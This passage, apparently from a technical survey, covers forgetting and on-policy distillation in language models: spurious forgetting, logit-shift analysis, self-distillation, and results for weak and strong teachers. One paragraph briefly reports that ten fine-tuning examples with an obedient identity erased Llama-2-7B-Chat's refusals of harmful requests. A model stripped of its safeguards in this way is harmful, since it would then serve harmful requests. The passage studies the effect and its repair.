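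To see whether the old facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues retrained the damaged model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the retraining could not supply missing facts. Yet accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 training steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. The researchers call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

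They found the same pattern in a released chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. It resisted every harmful request in a test until they trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, after which it resisted none. Training on ten refusals written by the original model raised the share of requests it resisted to about 99%. Like the repair for mathematics, this one used a small amount of the model's own earlier text.

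*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) explains how training can hide many facts at once. The experiment also used invented biographies, but divided the possible answers, such as home towns, into two halves. The model first learned about people in group A, whose answers came from the first half, and group B, whose answers came from the second. It then trained only on new people with answers from the second half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Group A never appeared in the later training, so the recovery could only have come from facts that had survived.

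The collapse happens because questions about different people resemble one another. In a simplified model, the internal representations of the old facts all move at a rate of about

−α · δ̄

where α measures how much the questions have in common and δ̄ is the average error gradient on the new facts. Since every new answer comes from the second half, these gradients all push towards it, and they push the old facts the same way.

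For example, suppose the model gives the right answer, Paris, a logit of 5. Rome, another town from the first half, gets 3, and Boston, from the second half, gets 1. A shared shift that raises Boston by 5 makes the model answer "Boston", but Paris still leads Rome by 2. Subtracting the shift restores the right answer. If training also changes the logits of Paris and Rome until Rome leads, subtracting the shift doesn't restore the right answer, and that fact is lost.

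The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that fixes the size of each internal representation. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, getting them right depends on that part, so training removes the shift and the model recovers the old facts. But changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the old facts' logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

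Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, by teaching it facts about either invented people or real products. Its recall of older facts dropped in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift kept helping with the new facts and training never reversed it. Even in the product case, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested only one fairly small model, and they expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data.

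Their account suggests that training a student on a teacher's text may push it in much the same direction on every prompt, because the teacher's style runs through all its answers. The student could then still have much of the ability it seems to have lost. The damage would also be unlikely to reverse while training continues on the teacher's text, because the shared shift keeps lowering the loss. None of these studies tested this directly for distillation.

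An engineer can test whether a damaged student still has a hidden ability by training it briefly on answers it gave to unrelated prompts before distillation, then repeating the tests. This requires a copy of the original student or a store of its answers. If the scores recover, the ability was hidden, though users could not benefit from it before the repair. If the scores do not recover, the ability may be gone, or the repair may have been too short or of the wrong kind.

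The original student can also act as the teacher to restore abilities lost in later training, as in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*. According to Yiran's notes on that work, training Qwen3-8B on a mixture with 70% company documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%, and on-policy distillation then raised it to 83%. The model's score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, so the repair did not undo what the model had learned from them.

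Some of the loss can be prevented. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the student rewrites each training answer in its own words before learning from it. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on the original examples of software tool use lowered its score on school mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5%, but fine-tuning on the rewritten answers lowered it only to 29.1%. The model also learned the new task slightly better from the rewritten answers, scoring 36.6% instead of 34.8%.

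Rewriting sometimes protects less. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on programming data, its tool-use score fell from 19.6% to 3.6% with the original answers and to 8.0% with rewritten ones. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting even when models trained on their own correct answers.

Two other precautions limit how much the weights change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability. Zheng and colleagues froze the model's lowest layers, which raised accuracy from 11% to 44% after a sequence of tasks. The other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

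### Small teachers that are better at the task

Several papers from 2026 call on-policy distillation from a small model into a larger one "weak-to-strong". In most of their experiments, however, the small teacher had been through reward-based training and was better than the student at the task. The table shows each student's score before and after plain on-policy distillation. The teacher was worse than its student only in the last row.

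| Experiment | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, programming | 57.6 | 61.5 | 58.7 |
| Park and colleagues, mathematics | 25.98 | 38.66 | 39.44 |
| Park and colleagues, logic and number puzzles | 5.04 | 44.65 | 42.83 |
| Park and colleagues, programming | 27.71 | 38.15 | 38.46 |
| Park and colleagues, visual tool use | 54.83 | 67.74 | 65.57 |
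| Feng and colleagues, mathematics | 56.7 | 51.3 | About 50 |

Park and colleagues average their final scores over five points in training, so these scores understate the students' performance at the end of training if scores were still rising. Their learning curves for mathematics and puzzles rise quickly, then level off near the teacher's score. The minimum of the loss predicts this plateau, however much larger the student is.

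In the mathematics experiment by Yu and colleagues, on-policy distillation closed 93% of the gap between the 8-billion-parameter student and its 4-billion-parameter teacher. Because the teacher was more accurate than the student, this result gives no evidence that a student can safely learn from a less accurate teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text did nearly as well in mathematics, scoring 45.7, and slightly better than on-policy distillation in programming, scoring 59.7 against 58.7. Both models came from the Qwen3 family, so the teacher's style was probably familiar to the student.

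Fine-tuning on the teacher's text can also outperform on-policy distillation if wrong solutions are removed. Park and colleagues compared methods on one set of competition problems and two kinds of puzzle. Students trained only on teacher solutions with verified answers averaged 48.64, compared with 45.67 for on-policy distillation.

Yu and colleagues also tested their mathematics student on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where its score rose from 38.9 to 54.4, slightly above the teacher's 51.8. This gain and the drop of only 0.4 points on IFBench described earlier give no clear sign of general damage, but two tests cover little of what a language model can do.

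A stronger teacher does not always improve the student more. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Roles, Pathologies, and Regulations* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved quickly at first with ordinary Qwen3 teachers. It hardly improved with a stronger teacher trained with rewards, and its accuracy on competition problems stayed near 2%. The paper attributes this to the large difference between the two models' distributions, which made the teacher's token probabilities a poor guide to which of the student's solutions were right.

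Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a related effect in a small model, JustRL-1.5B. They distilled into it from each of two teachers in the same family, a 1.5-billion-parameter model much weaker than the student and a 7-billion-parameter model stronger than it. The results were similar, apparently because the two teachers reason in much the same way. The paper concludes that a higher score is not enough to make a teacher useful, and that the teacher needs a way of thinking compatible with the student's and abilities that are new to the student.

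### Teachers that are worse at the task

Feng and colleagues give the clearest result for a teacher that was weaker than its student. The student, R1-Distill-7B, scored 56.7 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3. Plain on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50.

The student lost its whole lead of 5.4 points and perhaps a little more. Roth and colleagues' image classifiers typically lost only about 17% of their lead. One possible reason for the difference is that this teacher and student came from closely related models and already reasoned alike, which would make full imitation easier. The score averages many attempts at each problem, but there are only 30 problems, so a drop of 6.7 points is equivalent to solving two fewer.

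A different paper, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* (2026), looked at individual problems. The teacher was better overall, but on problems that only the student could solve, letting the teacher replace tokens in the student's solutions lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 18.8%. This fits the expected loss on problems that only the student can solve, but it rests on only 16 solutions, of which five were correct without the teacher's replacements and three with them.

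In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), an already competent student gained nothing from any version of on-policy distillation on hard competition problems. In three repeats of one version, its accuracy changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, so the average loss of 8.9 points is very uncertain. The student's divergence from the teacher kept falling while its accuracy declined. The same procedure raised a weaker student's score on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%.

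The main remedy is to transfer the change that training made in the weak model, rather than copy the model itself. Suppose reward-based training raised the weak model's probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.4, and the student already gives it 0.7. Plain matching pulls the student down towards 0.4. Yu and colleagues instead add the weak model's change in logits to the student's original logits, which gives a target of about 0.86 if there are only two possible tokens. This raised their student's mathematics score to 51.8, above the teacher's 48.8. They also used the difference between two models of different sizes, neither trained for the task and both weaker than the student, and raised the student's score from 17.0 to 23.0. Feng and colleagues use the change as a reward for the student's own text, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. This raised their student's score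 from 56.7 to 63.1, whereas plain distillation had lowered it. Park and colleagues train the student on rewards for correct answers and use the weak model's change only to strengthen part of each update. In their own comparison on three tasks, this averaged 60.81, against 49.22 for Yu and colleagues' method and 37.81 for Feng and colleagues'. The last of these did worse than plain on-policy distillation. All three methods need a suitable second version of the weak model to compare it with, and Feng and colleagues warn that theirs can fail when the weak model's change has little meaning for the text that the student writes.
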